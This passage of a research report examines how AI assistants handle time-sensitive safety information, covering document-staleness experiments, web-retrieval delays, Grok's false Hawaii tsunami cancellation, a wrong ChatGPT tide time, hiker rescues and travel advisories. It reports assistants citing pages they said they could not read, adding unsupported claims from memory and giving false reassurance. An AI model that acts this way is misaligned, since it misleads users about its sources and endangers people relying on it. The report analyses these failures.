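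The instruction resembles what a developer might reasonably write, since a search tool is supposed to correct outdated memory and the model should trust what it finds for that purpose. In the same study, current documents corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers that the open models had got wrong. But the models also followed bad documents, so this trust works well only if the search tool supplies good ones.

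When the old document was labeled "most current", without any instruction to follow it, Qwen's share of overturned answers rose from 37% to 61%, while Llama's hardly changed. Web pages about hazards often have similar labels, such as the heading "Current conditions", which remain in a stored copy however old it is.

### Dates and end times

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help. They chose 50 cases in which the old guidance stopped applying on a specific day. They gave the model the same document twice, once with a question dated before that day and once with the question dated after it. The model should have given the old answer the first time and the new answer the second time.

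Each model's score was how often it gave the old answer while the guidance was valid, minus how often it did so afterwards. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.12 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14. When a sentence stated when the guidance stopped applying, they scored 1.00 and 0.94. When a small table gave the same information, both scored 1.00. The smaller versions of these models improved much less and never scored above 0.42.

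Official alerts usually include an expiry time, which is the information that large models used best. A search tool loses it by passing on the text of a flood warning without the "expires" field. A note that the page dates from this morning is probably a poor substitute. Software can also add a statement to the model's input that a warning has expired, an approach that worked well for past appointments.

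Asking a model to identify old documents isn't enough. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but when it answered questions with such a document and the instruction to follow it, it still got 35 of 53 wrong. (It also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its warnings weren't worth much.)

Choosing newer documents before the model saw them helped a little. When the dates were correct, a simple ranking rule reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The rule made little difference when dates were missing, and it never chose the current document when they were wrong. The date a stored page was copied is easy to confuse with the date of its information, so a rule that prefers newer pages could choose last week's tide times because somebody copied them this morning.

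None of the 317 cases concerned weather or travel, so the results, like those of TempoMed-Bench, apply most directly to rules that change every few years. A model has no correct memory of this afternoon's flood warning to compare with an old page, so it will probably follow the old page at least as readily as in those cases.

### What "I checked the web" can mean

An assistant could truthfully say "I checked the web" after reading a live page, an eleven-hour-old copy, or a page whose warning map never loaded. Chen and colleagues found that none of the services showed the user how old a copy was. Without knowing a copy's age, neither the user nor the model can apply the half-life formula or any other time limit.

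An assistant may cite a page without having read it. Grok cited the page in nearly every answer about the 90 homepages, but in 46% of the answers it also said that it couldn't read the page. Users who follow the link will see the live version, which may differ from what the assistant read. They can use it to check the hazard, but not to tell whether the assistant checked it properly.

An assistant that searches may still write part of its answer from memory. Amani and colleagues compared each claim in the answers with the pages the assistant had found. At least 15% to 20% of the claims had no support in any of those pages and probably came from the model's memory. In ChatGPT's answers, unsupported claims scored 2.84 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the nearest citation. An assistant could therefore quote today's low-tide time from a good source and add,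 from memory, that the crossing stays open for three hours before and after.

The statement would be much more useful if it included when the software fetched the page and when the authority issued the information. The software has to supply the fetch time. The issue time is often on the page itself, so even an old copy includes it, and if the assistant quotes "issued at 10:21", the user can work out how old the information is.

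An empty list of alerts is harder to date because it has no alert with a time of issue. If the page has no "last updated" line and the software doesn't report when it fetched the copy, the assistant can't tell whether the copy is from a minute ago or from yesterday, so it has no basis for telling a walker that there are no alerts now.

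## Incident reports: a tsunami warning, a tide time and mountain rescues

None of the tests so far involved people using an assistant's answers on a beach or a mountain. News reports describe such cases, but they almost never include the conversation. They usually give the user's memory of the question, a rescuer's view of what happened and the outcome, but not what the assistant wrote or whether it searched. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the problem: a false claim about a tsunami warning in Hawaii, a wrong low-tide time in Wales and three mountain rescues in North America.

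### Hawaii, 29 July 2025

The Hawaii incident is the best documented because the assistant answered in public. It was xAI's Grok, which is built into the social network X and replies there to anyone who tags it. SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, collected some of its replies in an article that The Star republished as *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*. Most of the official times below come from Steven Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, who reviewed the day for the news site Civil Beat.

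| Hawaii time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:25 pm | A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula |
| 2:43 pm | The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning for all of Hawaii, expecting waves of 3 to 10 feet in exposed harbours |
| 3:23 pm | According to Grok, the centre cancelled the warning. In fact, the warning stayed in force |
| Four minutes after the false claim | Grok correctly told another user that warnings were active and evacuations were going on |
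| About 7:15 pm | The first waves arrived |
| About 10:38 pm | The centre downgraded the warning to an advisory |
| 11:05 pm | Maui County lifted its evacuation orders |

Grok wrote that the centre had cancelled the warning "after data showed no significant waves. No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe." This is explicit false reassurance, like the Tucson answer that prompted Fadurudeen's study. According to SFGATE, Grok repeated the claim to several users and cited sources incorrectly. SFGATE reported that the reply was posted on "Tuesday evening". Grok gave the cancellation time as 3:23 pm in Honolulu, which was 6:23 pm in San Francisco, so it may have posted the reply at about that time.

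Checking the times would have exposed part of the error. The waves needed nearly six hours to reach Hawaii, so at 3:23 pm they were still almost four hours away. Although a warning centre can cancel a warning before the waves are due if deep-ocean sensors show that the tsunami is small, nobody could have known by then that "no impacts occurred".

Grok needed current information to give one user the correct reply, so an old knowledge cutoff doesn't explain its mistake with the other. In that case, it either lacked the information or misused it. SFGATE's reporter didn't identify the version of Grok or the text it drew on, so any explanation is partly a guess.

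Grok may have mixed up several alerts from the same month. *Tsunami fears trigger alert messages* (Dengler, 2025), a column by the geologist Lori Dengler published three days before the earthquake, describes two of them. On 16 July, an earthquake off Alaska led to a tsunami warning, which the authorities cancelled after a deep-ocean sensor helped confirm that the tsunami was small. On 20 July, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake off Kamchatka led to a tsunami watch for Hawaii. American centres issued 13 messages about the second earthquake and its foreshocks alone. Text about a cancelled warning, a small wave, Kamchatka and Hawaii was therefore already online, and Grok's false reply has much the same elements. But the resemblance doesn't prove that Grok used any of that text. It may have repeated a rumour from another user or made the cancellation up.

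A stored copy of the official page from before the earthquake is a less likely cause. Chen and colleagues later found delays of about eight hours with Grok 4.3, but a page saved that morning would have shown no warning at all, rather than one cancelled at 3:23 pm.

Whatever the cause, a narrow rule could have prevented this error. An assistant should not report a cancellation until it finds a message from the warning centre that refers to that specific warning. If it finds no such message, the safe assumption is that the warning still stands.

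People on social media also complained that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries above its ordinary search results, gave inaccurate information about official warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who had added "+ai" to a search to bring up a summary, called the text "dangerously wrong". This evidence is weaker than the evidence about Grok because SFGATE didn't quote any of the disputed text or say when it appeared.

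Google spokesperson Ned Adriance replied that Search updates quickly and automatically as new web content appears, and that it now showed a dedicated alert feature to people searching about the tsunami. That feature may well have helped, but Adriance didn't address whether the summaries were wrong before it was added. X did not answer SFGATE's questions. Grok generated the reply "We'll improve accuracy" to one user who complained, but this was not a commitment by the company.

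Neither Businger nor SFGATE reported casualties or major damage, but gauges measured crests of 5.7 feet at Kahului, 4.9 feet at Hilo and 4 feet at Haleʻiwa, all above the 1-metre level that justifies a tsunami warning. Businger criticises the authorities for sounding alarms statewide when the south shores saw no measurable waves, but he doesn't suggest that anyone should have been told at 3:23 pm that Hawaii was safe.

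### Sully Island, 2025

In the Welsh incident, two swimmers went out to Sully Island after asking ChatGPT for the time of low tide, which an authority had calculated long before they asked. "It said 9:30 am," one of them told the news site WalesOnline, adding that conditions were completely different when they came back. Gordon Hadfield, who owns a restaurant on the shore, saw them trying to wade back and shouted through a megaphone for them to turn around.

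Tangermann's headline, *Two People Almost Drown After Asking ChatGPT When Low Tide Was*, goes further than the events in the article, where a warning reached the swimmers in time and no lifeboat took part. A spokesperson for the lifeboat charity RNLI did say, though, that volunteers and people like Hadfield had "almost certainly saved lives". The article also describes the place loosely. It puts the island "thousands of feet" offshore, while a 2018 RNLI news release gives the distance as 400 metres, or about 1,300 feet. It also has the tide "rising" at eight miles per hour. RNLI's *Eight people rescued from Sully Island in five days* gives that figure as the speed at which water can surge through the channel, fast enough to knock a person over in water halfway up the calf.

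Tide times don't depend on recent news. UK Hydrographic Office's *EasyTide FAQs* explain how the agency predicts them. A gauge first records the water level at a particular place, and an analysis of the record gives a set of numbers called tidal constants. A computer can then predict the tide there for any period. In simplified form, the calculation is:

height at time t = average level + A₁ cos(s₁t − g₁) + A₂ cos(s₂t − g₂) + …

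Each cosine stands for one regular influence on the tide, such as the twice-daily pull of the moon or of the sun. Its speed, s, comes from astronomy. Its size, A, and delay, g, come from the gauge record and differ from place to place. The UK Hydrographic Office publishes the results every year in tide tables, on its website and through a data service for other software, according to its *Tidal Harmonic Analysis and Prediction*.

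A later knowledge cutoff would therefore not have fixed ChatGPT's answer. The right time may even have been online before the model's training ended, but a model can't be expected to reproduce every line of every port's tide table. ChatGPT needed to look up the tide time for that date and place. The published account doesn't show whether ChatGPT didn't search, or searched and used the wrong line.

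An assistant searching for a tide time could read another day's row or another port's table. As a rough guide, high water at the largest tides comes at about 7:00 in Plymouth and 16:00 in London. Because there are two tides a day, the nearest high waters at the two ports are about three and a half hours apart. EasyTide gives times in Greenwich Mean Time and lets users add an hour for British Summer Time, so anyone who overlooks the setting in summer will be an hour out.

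An hour's error in the tide time matters at Sully Island. According to *Sully Island*, a British Mountaineering Council guide for climbers, people can usually cross for two to two and a half hours either side of low tide. Suppose low tide is at 8:00 but a visitor thinks it is at 9:30. The crossing will close between 10:00 and 10:30, but the visitor will expect it to stay open until at least 11:30.

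A correct tide time may not be enough either. Bro Radio, a local station, reported on two women who had checked the tide times and followed the RNLI's safety advice. High tide was due at 8 pm, and they started back just before 5 pm, but the causeway was already under water. They hadn't checked how high the tide would be that day. The climbers' rule would have had them back by about 4:15 pm. An assistant that gave them only the correct time of high tide would have left them in the same position. Weather can also raise the sea level. Low air pressure seldom adds more than about 0.3 metres, but a storm surge can add far more.

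People were getting stuck on Sully Island years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In 2017, the RNLI's Penarth station went out more than 20 times to people cut off by the tide, and visitors trapped on Sully Island accounted for a third of its call-outs that year. Another rescue there took place on 14 August 2022, when the RNLI noted that the sea can deepen by as much as 12 metres within six hours. More recently, the charity's volunteers rescued eight people from the island in five days shortly before Easter. Their account doesn't mention a chatbot, but perhaps nobody asked the eight whether they had used one.

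It is also unclear what the two swimmers would have done without ChatGPT. Researchers at Bangor University surveyed 1,368 people in the UK and Ireland and found that 15% had at some point been cut off by the tide, or nearly so, and that only half check tide times before visiting a beach. If the swimmers would otherwise have opened a tide table, ChatGPT made them less safe. If they would have gone without checking, it may have made little difference, although a precise time such as 9:30 probably made them more confident than having no time at all.

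### Three mountain rescues

Hikers' mistakes are harder to trace to one wrong fact. A live source would help with old information about snow or closures, but not with somebody who keeps climbing past a sensible turning-back time. In the three best-known cases, out-of-date information about conditions played a smaller part than the headlines suggest.

#### Unnecessary Mountain, April 2025

On Sunday 20 April 2025, volunteers helped two hikers down from Unnecessary Mountain, near Vancouver. The pair had become unsteady while descending on snow, according to The Squamish Reporter's *Lions Bay SAR warns against using ChatGPT after rescue* (2025). They were wearing flat-soled sneakers, and rescuers asked for their shoe sizes and brought up boots and ski poles. The hikers had planned the trip with ChatGPT and Google Maps, according to Landymore's *AI Chatbots Are Putting Clueless Hikers in Danger*,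 which cites the Vancouver Sun.

This is the closest of the three incidents to a case of outdated conditions, because the hazard was snow. But an assistant could have mentioned snow without a live report. Stephen Hui, who writes hiking guides to the area, told the Vancouver Sun that hikers can really only reach the mountain tops from July to October. A model could learn that from an old guidebook, but it would also need the date of the hike, which the user may not have given. Brent Calkin, the leader of the rescue team, tried ChatGPT himself and found that the quality of the answer depended heavily on the quality of the question.

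Nobody quoted in these reports said what ChatGPT had told the hikers. ChatGPT may have left out the snow, or the hikers may have skipped the line that mentioned it. They also kept going in sneakers after they could see the snow.

Two days earlier, the same team had answered a call from Brunswick Mountain, where hikers without mountaineering gear were stranded on steep snow near the summit. One hiker, whose phone was dead, got separated from the group and walked far off the route. This was the more serious of the two rescues, but the Squamish Reporter covers it in the last paragraph of a story about ChatGPT and doesn't mention a chatbot in connection with it.

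#### Mount Shasta, August 2026

Three novice hikers from Roseville, California, camped at about 8,400 feet on Mount Shasta on Saturday 29 August 2026. They set out for the summit at 3 am the next day, expecting an eight-hour climb, but arrived at about 7 pm, seven hours after the recommended turnaround time. They strayed off the Clear Creek Route into Mud Creek Canyon while descending in the dark, and one of them injured a knee in a fall. KTVU's *Hikers who used AI to plan trip had to be rescued* (2026) reports that they spent the night there before climbing rangers found them on Monday morning.

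The men told a sheriff's deputy that they relied heavily on Gemini for the route and for what to pack. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep". In a statement in ABC7 Chicago's *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026), it added that Gemini had advised far less food and water than the group needed, especially when the climb turned into an ordeal of several days.

This is a plausible supply error, but it is hard to judge because food for an eight-hour climb will look inadequate after two nights out, even if it was reasonable for the plan. Good advice would still include a margin for an unplanned night, which the sheriff's office says climbers on this route should be ready for. The public accounts don't include the packing list, the question that produced it or the name of the Gemini model.

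The rest of the day looks mainly like human misjudgement, and neither account mentions out-of-date information about conditions. By noon, the men had been climbing for nine hours and could see that they weren't at the top. Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* that they had also overestimated their fitness. Nick Meyers, who runs the Forest Service's climbing and avalanche centre there, gave them credit for doing some research but told her, "I think they kind of turned their brains off." If he is right, an assistant can contribute to a bad decision without giving a wrong fact, because people following its plan may pay less attention to signs that the plan is failing. However, a single remark from one ranger is weak evidence for this.

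The three men also made a smaller mistake by camping in a prohibited area near the springs of Clear Creek, according to a Forest Service account relayed by the American Alpine Institute. The cause is even less certain, because nobody has reported that Gemini chose the campsite. Meyers did meet another visitor on Shasta who had pitched her tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had told her she could.

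#### Crown Mountain, October 2026

In early October 2026, a helicopter crew lifted 16-year-old Bryce Gowryluk from a ledge on Crown Mountain, north of Vancouver. He had climbed onto the Widowmaker Arete, a steep ridge normally climbed with ropes. Accounts of how he got there changed within days.

On 7 October, Haro (2026) wrote in *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route* that the teenager had asked Claude for a route from the top of Grouse Mountain and that Claude had sent him "way off course". Two days later, Haro (2026) reported the teenager's own account in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*. Gowryluk said he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, and had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack. He said he never intended to climb the ridge, but took a wrong turn onto an unmarked route and kept going until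 the rock became too steep and smooth.

Other reports give Claude a larger role. 凤凰网's *16岁少年用Claude规划登山路线被困悬崖，事后表示不责怪AI* (2026), which relays an article in The New York Times, says Gowryluk used Claude to plan a new way up a mountain he had climbed before, and that he mistook the ridge for Crown Couloir, the gully he meant to climb. In another summary of the Times's reporting, InternetUA's *16-річний хлопець довірився ШІ та застряг на краю прірви* (2026), he calls the error "my mistake" but says he will never use AI to choose a hiking route again, which suggests that Claude did more than help him pack. The accounts also disagree on the date: Haro gives 4 October, while the others give Saturday, which was 3 October.

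Most likely, Claude had some part in choosing the route but did not direct him onto the ridge. If he mistook one feature of the mountain for another, even a perfect written route would have failed at that point. Paul Markey, who managed the search, told him that Claude knew nothing about the area. That is a fair warning about using a written answer to navigate complicated ground, but it doesn't establish that the answer was wrong.

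The table sorts what the reports support in each case.

| Rescue | Old or missing conditions | Wrong route or supplies | Hikers' own choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary Mountain, ChatGPT and Google Maps | Possibly: the hikers did not expect snow, which is normal there in April | Sneakers; what ChatGPT advised is unknown | Carried on after reaching snow |
| Mount Shasta, Gemini | None reported | Too little food and water, according to the sheriff's office | Summited seven hours after the turnaround time and descended in the dark |
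| Crown Mountain, Claude, Google Maps and AllTrails | None reported | Claude's part in the route is disputed | Hiked alone, took a wrong turn and kept climbing |

None of the three rescues depended on conditions that had changed that day, so they are poor evidence about stale information, although people often cite them as warnings about AI and safety. The tsunami case, which involved no rescue, is much better evidence.

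### Whether AI is causing more rescues

People are using AI more to plan trips. Chip Jenkins, the superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, told Peterson that the share of visitors who report using AI for travel information went "from zero to 26%" over the past year. The figure covers all travel information, so some of those visitors may have asked about hotels but not trails.

Rescue numbers have not so far shown the rise that might be expected if AI were making hikers much less safe. Meyers's office on Mount Shasta handles about a dozen rescues a year, and in October he expected 2026 to be an average year. Wyoming had recorded 312 search and rescue calls in 2026 when Peterson wrote, compared with 466 in 2025 and 377 in 2024.

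The Wyoming figures compare part of 2026 with all of 2024 and 2025. Peterson's article appeared on 23 October, ten weeks before the end of the year. If the count ran up to about that date, calls had averaged just over one a day. Wyoming would need more than two a day for the rest of the year to match 2025, so the 2026 total will probably be lower. But 2026 could still pass 2024 at close to its current pace, and whether calls rose or fell depends on which earlier year is used for comparison.

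Stable totals also can't rule out a real effect, because the effect could be large for AI users and still small in the total. Suppose that 26% of hikers use AI and that using it multiplies their chance of needing rescue by r. The total number of rescues then changes by this factor:

1 + 0.26 × (r − 1)

If AI doubled the risk, rescues would rise by 26%. On Mount Shasta, that would mean about 15 a year instead of 12. Chance alone commonly moves a yearly count of 12 by three or four, so nobody would notice. In Wyoming, a 26% rise would add about 100 calls to the 2024 figure. But calls there rose by 89 between 2024 and 2025 and then probably fell, which suggests that weather, visitor numbers and other causes can produce changes of that size. An AI effect would have to be very large, or last for years, to stand out.

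One local team did report an increase. Maria Masiar, a search manager with the Lions Bay team, told The Narwhal, a Canadian magazine, that the team usually has four or five calls in July but had already had ten by late that month. If the true average were 4.5, chance alone would produce ten or more calls in only about 2% of Julys, so something may have changed. But among many rescue teams, a few will have an unusual month every year, and a busy team is more likely to be in the news. The causes Masiar listed included dehydration, falls and wasps. She also mentioned AI, but the rescue that prompted her remark involved Google Maps, which had estimated 5 hours and 13 minutes for a hike that can take 8 to 14 hours.

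That mix-up is common, and it makes any count of "AI rescues" unreliable. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents in which software writes the summaries. OECD's *Google Maps AI Error Endangers Hiker on Mount Fromme* (2023) is about a trail that appeared on Google Maps but did not exist. Its stated reason for inclusion is that Google Maps uses AI for mapping. By that standard, almost any error in a modern map is an AI incident. The entry also mentions at least one death, but John Blown of North Shore Rescue told The Narwhal that the false trail had led to "quite a few rescues and a near fatality".

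OECD's *Hikers Stranded on Unnecessary Mountain After Relying on ChatGPT* describes ChatGPT's output as "inaccurate or insufficiently detailed" and its role as "pivotal", although the news reports don't include the output. Masiar described a rescue of people who wanted to write a song about climbing a mountain and had asked AI to suggest one. It recommended "Mount Unnecessary", which may be the same mountain. The rescue could be the April 2025 one or another, so someone counting incidents from news stories would have to guess.

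### What reports without a denominator can show

To calculate how often AI users need rescue, we would need to know how many needed it and how many made similar trips. News reports describe a few rescues but don't include the total number of trips. They don't cover hikers who ask an assistant about a route and return safely, or who stay home because it mentioned snow. The evidence from Hawaii has a similar gap, because people shared screenshots of Grok's errors and had little reason to share its correct replies.

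As more people use AI, reports of rescued AI users will become more common even if AI has no effect on safety. If 26% of the hikers on Mount Shasta used AI and it made no difference, about three of the dozen rescues in an average year would still involve somebody who had used it. Peterson describes one for 2026. Nobody seems to have asked the other parties whether they used AI, so it would be absurd to conclude from one rescue in twelve that AI users needed rescue only about a quarter as often as everyone else. People who argue that AI users need rescue more often rely on the same kind of evidence.

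Rescue teams could get a much better answer by asking everyone they help, "What did you use to plan this trip?" They, or the park, would also need to ask a sample of people who returned safely from the same trails. If 26% of the safe hikers had used AI and using it doubled the risk of needing rescue, about 41% of the rescued hikers would have used it. A rough calculation suggests that about 70 rescues, with a large sample of safe hikers, would usually be enough to tell those two figures apart. Collecting that many would take nearly six years on Mount Shasta. Wyoming has about 70 calls every ten weeks, although not all are for hikers.

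For this comparison, researchers would have to match people with similar experience on similar routes, because novices may be more likely both to ask an assistant and to get into trouble. Experienced people also need rescuing. One of the rescues that the Mount Shasta Avalanche Center documented in 2025 was of an experienced backcountry skier who had injured his leg on his last run. Rescue services that already write up their calls could add a line on how the person planned the trip, and include the assistant's actual answer if the person is willing to share it.

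An incident can prove that a failure is possible even when its frequency is unknown. On 29 July 2025, Grok had access to current posts but announced the end of a tsunami warning that was still in force. This one well-documented case is enough to show that access to current posts does not always prevent such an error.

Researchers can also turn an incident into a test of how often an assistant makes the same error. They could ask for low tide at Sully Island on a hundred different dates and compare every answer with the official table, which would show whether 9:30 was a rare slip or a typical answer. They could ask about Unnecessary Mountain in April and in August, with and without mentioning sneakers, and count how often the assistant brings up snow. For tsunamis, they could replay the afternoon's messages from Hawaii and ask every few minutes whether the warning was still in force.

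## Travel advice: entry rules, closures and conflict

Questions about foreign travel depend on facts that change at different speeds. A visa rule may stay the same for years, while a conflict can close a country's airspace within hours. Governments publish dated advice on both, so an assistant's answers about a country are easier to check than its answers about a trail.

### How government advisories work

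The US State Department gives every destination a level from 1 to 4. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO) instead uses two fixed phrases when it considers the risk unacceptably high. The table follows the State Department's *Travel Advisories* and the FCDO's *About Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office travel advice*.

| | US State Department | FCDO |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1: exercise normal precautions; 2: exercise increased caution; 3: reconsider travel; 4: do not travel | Advice against "all but essential travel" or "all travel" |
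| Routine review | Levels 1 and 2 every 12 months; levels 3 and 4 at least every six months | Constant, with no fixed interval |
| Unscheduled changes | Whenever conditions change substantially, including changes to US government staffing | As quickly as possible, sometimes several times a day in a crisis |
| Audience | US citizens | British nationals; the entry rules cover full British citizen passports |

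An American travel advisory with an old date can still be current. In August 2026, the advisories for Zambia (Level 1) and Zimbabwe (Level 2) still had dates from mid-2023. If the State Department carried out its annual reviews, it left the dates unchanged. An assistant that rejected every advisory dated more than a year ago would reject some current advice.

Risk can also vary widely within a country that has a single advisory level. Mexico as a whole is at Level 2, but in 2025 the State Department told Americans not to travel to six Mexican states, including Sinaloa and Guerrero, according to The Week's *This is what you should know about State Department travel advisories*. An assistant that gives only the national level would be correct, but its answer could lead someone to travel to Sinaloa.

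British advice can also determine whether a traveller is insured. The FCDO warns that travelling against its advice could invalidate a policy, and Goodtogo Insurance gives no cover where the FCDO advises against all travel or all but essential travel. Other policies differ, and only the insurer can decide a claim. A British traveller who misses a change in the advice could face a large hospital bill after an ordinary car accident.

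### Levels remembered from training

Most levels stay the same for a long time. A July 2025 copy of the State Department's page lists 50 destinations, and 48 of them had the same level in August 2026. New Caledonia had dropped from Level 3 to Level 2. Macau is also at Level 3 in the older list and Level 2 in the newer one, but its issue date is the same in both, so one entry is probably a mistake.

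A model that repeated the 2025 list would therefore have been correct about 96% of the time. But none of the 50 destinations is in the Gulf, where levels changed abruptly. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that the State Department raised Bahrain from Level 2 to Level 3 on 28 February 2026 and Qatar from Level 1 to Level 3 the next day. A model trained on text from 2025 would recommend normal precautions in Qatar, understating the danger. It would also overstate the danger in New Caledonia, which might put people off a trip needlessly.

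An update can relax travel advice for some areas and keep it in place for others. In one update, the FCDO stopped advising against all travel to Israel and Palestine as a whole, but kept that advice for Gaza, parts of the West Bank, parts of northern Israel and the occupied Golan Heights. An assistant that relied on the old advice would be too cautious about Tel Aviv, while one that used only the first half of the update would be far too relaxed about Gaza.

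### Qatar, 28 February 2026

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran, and Iranian missiles and drones soon threatened the Gulf states. *Airspace closures following Israeli and US strikes on Iran* (2026), a running log by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24, records when the service saw each NOTAM, an official notice to pilots. The times below for British travel advice come from the update history of the FCDO's *Qatar* (2026) and appear to be UK time, which matches UTC in February. The dates when airlines resumed service come from *Travel* (2026), by Qatar's Government Communications Office.

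| Time in UTC (Doha is three hours ahead) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February, 06:45 | Flightradar24 reported Israeli strikes on Iran |
| 09:09 | It reported NOTAMs closing the airspace over Doha and Bahrain |
| 10:04 | The FCDO told British nationals in Qatar to shelter immediately because of reported missile attacks |
| 23:42 | The FCDO advised against all but essential travel to Qatar |
| 1 March | The State Department raised Qatar from Level 1 to Level 3 |
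| 7 March, 05:36 | Flightradar24 reported the first Qatar Airways departure from Doha in a week, an evacuation flight |
| 13 March | Qatar Airways resumed scheduled flights through limited corridors |
| 20 April | Qatar let foreign airlines return |
| 18 June | The FCDO withdrew its advice against travel |

Suppose someone in Doha had asked an assistant at noon UTC on 28 February whether the city was safe, and the assistant had read pages saved 24 hours earlier. Those pages would have shown Level 1, open airspace and a general British caution about regional tension. The answer "Exercise normal precautions" would have matched them, but the FCDO had told people to shelter two hours before the question. An eleven-hour-old copy, the typical delay Chen and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 5, would also have predated the first strikes.

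An assistant that looks up only a country's advisory level can miss the start of a war, even with a live source. The American level was still 1 that afternoon, and the FCDO's formal advice against travel came more than 14 hours after the report of the closure. Local alerts came much sooner. Gulf Times' *Ministry of Interior Urges the Public to stay away* (2026) carried the Qatari government's instruction to stay indoors at 1:05 pm in Doha, a minute after the FCDO's. Manila Bulletin's *US Embassy in Qatar issues shelter-in-place order* (2026) shows that the American embassy issued its order within about half an hour of that.

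The level can also stay the same while the advice becomes more urgent. On 2 March, the State Department ordered non-emergency staff and their families to leave Qatar. Its *Qatar Travel Advisory* (2026), issued that day, strongly encouraged other Americans to "depart now" but kept the level at 3.

#### When would the airspace reopen?

Each NOTAM had an expiry time, and Flightradar24 compiled these into lists of estimated reopening times. All seven lists it published from 1 to 6 March showed Qatar's closure ending later the same day, and each time the authorities extended it. Flightradar24 warned its readers to expect this, but an assistant that passed on only the time could have sent a traveller to the airport day after day. As with a flood warning, the expiry time is a reason to check for the next notice.

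The word "open" was also ambiguous. On 10 March, the NOTAM still listed the airspace as closed, yet Flightradar24 expected 16 Qatar Airways flights to leave Doha that day with special permission. OSAC, a State Department body that shares security information, published an embassy alert from early March that listed the air and sea routes as closed but the Salwa land crossing to Saudi Arabia as open.

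#### Shorter and more local closures

A day-old page can also miss a closure. On 23 June 2025, Qatar closed its airspace shortly before an Iranian missile strike on the Al Udeid airbase. The closure lasted about four and a half hours, according to Bernama's *Qatar, Kuwait And Bahrain Lift Restrictions On Airspace Flights* (2025). The Peninsula published *Qatar reopens airspace after brief suspension* (2025) at 12:12 am the next day. Someone who checked at noon on both days would have found the airspace open both times. A page saved during the closure would have wrongly shown the airspace as closed the next morning.

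Sometimes the answer depends on which airport the traveller will use. On 10 October 2026, a Houthi attack on Riyadh's main airport killed 12 people and injured 309, according to Xinhua's *U.S. State Department urges "extreme caution" at all major airports* (2026). The next day, the US mission recommended avoiding that airport and using extreme caution at the others. Nine days after the attack, Riyadh's airport was still closed, but those in Jeddah, Dammam and Medina were operating, according to Pavithran's *UAE flight status today*. The Level 3 advisory that covered Saudi Arabia in August dated from March and couldn't have helped anyone choose between Riyadh and Jeddah.

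### Travellers misled about entry rules

Several travellers have blamed chatbots for wrong visa advice. None of the published accounts shows that a rule had changed, so the errors may not have come from outdated information.

In March 2025, Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist, missed a conference in Chile because he had no visa. ChatGPT had told him he didn't need one, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), whose summary is AI-generated. An Australian minister repeated the story in the foreign ministry's *Interview with Cameron Furlong, 2SER The Daily* and cited a survey of 2,000 Australians aged 18 to 30, in which one in three had used AI to plan overseas travel.

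Neither account gives Pollard's exact question, the model's version or the history of Chile's rule. ChatGPT may have repeated an old rule, given the rule for another nationality or simply been wrong. To determine which happened, we would need to know when Chile began requiring visas from Australians and what information ChatGPT had about Pollard's passport.

NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* reports that in August 2025 airline staff refused to let the Spanish influencer Mery Caldass and her partner board a flight to Puerto Rico. They had no ESTA, the online authorisation that visa-free visitors need to enter the United States. Puerto Rico is US territory, so the same rule applies there. Caldass said she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and "it said no", according to Ata's *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video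 goes viral*.

That answer was correct but incomplete. Spanish tourists don't need a visa, but the United States has required them to have an ESTA since 2009, so a later knowledge cutoff wouldn't have helped. The assistant needed to tell the couple what they had to have to board, even though they had asked only about a visa.

A third traveller, Rita Santos, reached a remote crossing between Vietnam and Cambodia after a chatbot told her she could get a visa on arrival. Officials would not issue one to someone of her nationality. She paid a $250 emergency fee and waited for hours in 40°C heat, according to CMOtech Asia. The story comes from iVisa, which sells help with visas and so benefits from distrust of chatbots. If the story is accurate, the chatbot probably gave a rule that was true for other passports or other crossings. Nothing suggests that the rule had recently changed.

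Australia's foreign ministry now warns travellers that the risks of using AI tools include incorrect visa advice and outdated transport details, according to the travel news site Karryon.

### One question with many correct answers

The answer to "Do I need a visa?" depends on the traveller's nationality and destination. With roughly 200 of each, there are about 40,000 combinations, even before considering the purpose and length of the trip. The answer may also depend on whether the traveller has a second passport or is entering by land or air. An assistant that answers confidently without mentioning nationality is therefore guessing which passport the traveller holds.

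The route matters as well, because the FCDO's advice against travel applies even to people changing planes. In late March 2026, a British tourist flying from London to Bangkok through Doha was travelling against official advice because of the stop in Qatar. An assistant asked only "Is Thailand safe?" would have had no reason to look up Qatar. The *Australian Air Passenger Travel Guide*, from Australia's Department of Infrastructure, tells passengers to check every destination and transit point.

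Governments also disagree about the same place at the same time. The FCDO withdrew its advice against travel to Qatar in June 2026, but the State Department still had the country at Level 3 in August. A British and an American traveller asking about Qatar that month should have received different official advice. An assistant that quotes official advice should name the government that issued it and the date.

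Travel advice may change before a trip begins, and the FCDO states that it cannot tell people how. An assistant can report today's advice for a trip in three months, but the traveller has to check again before paying and before leaving.

### The missing audit

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how often assistants give the right travel advisory or tourist entry rule. Assistants search more often for travel questions than for many others, but that doesn't show whether their answers are right.

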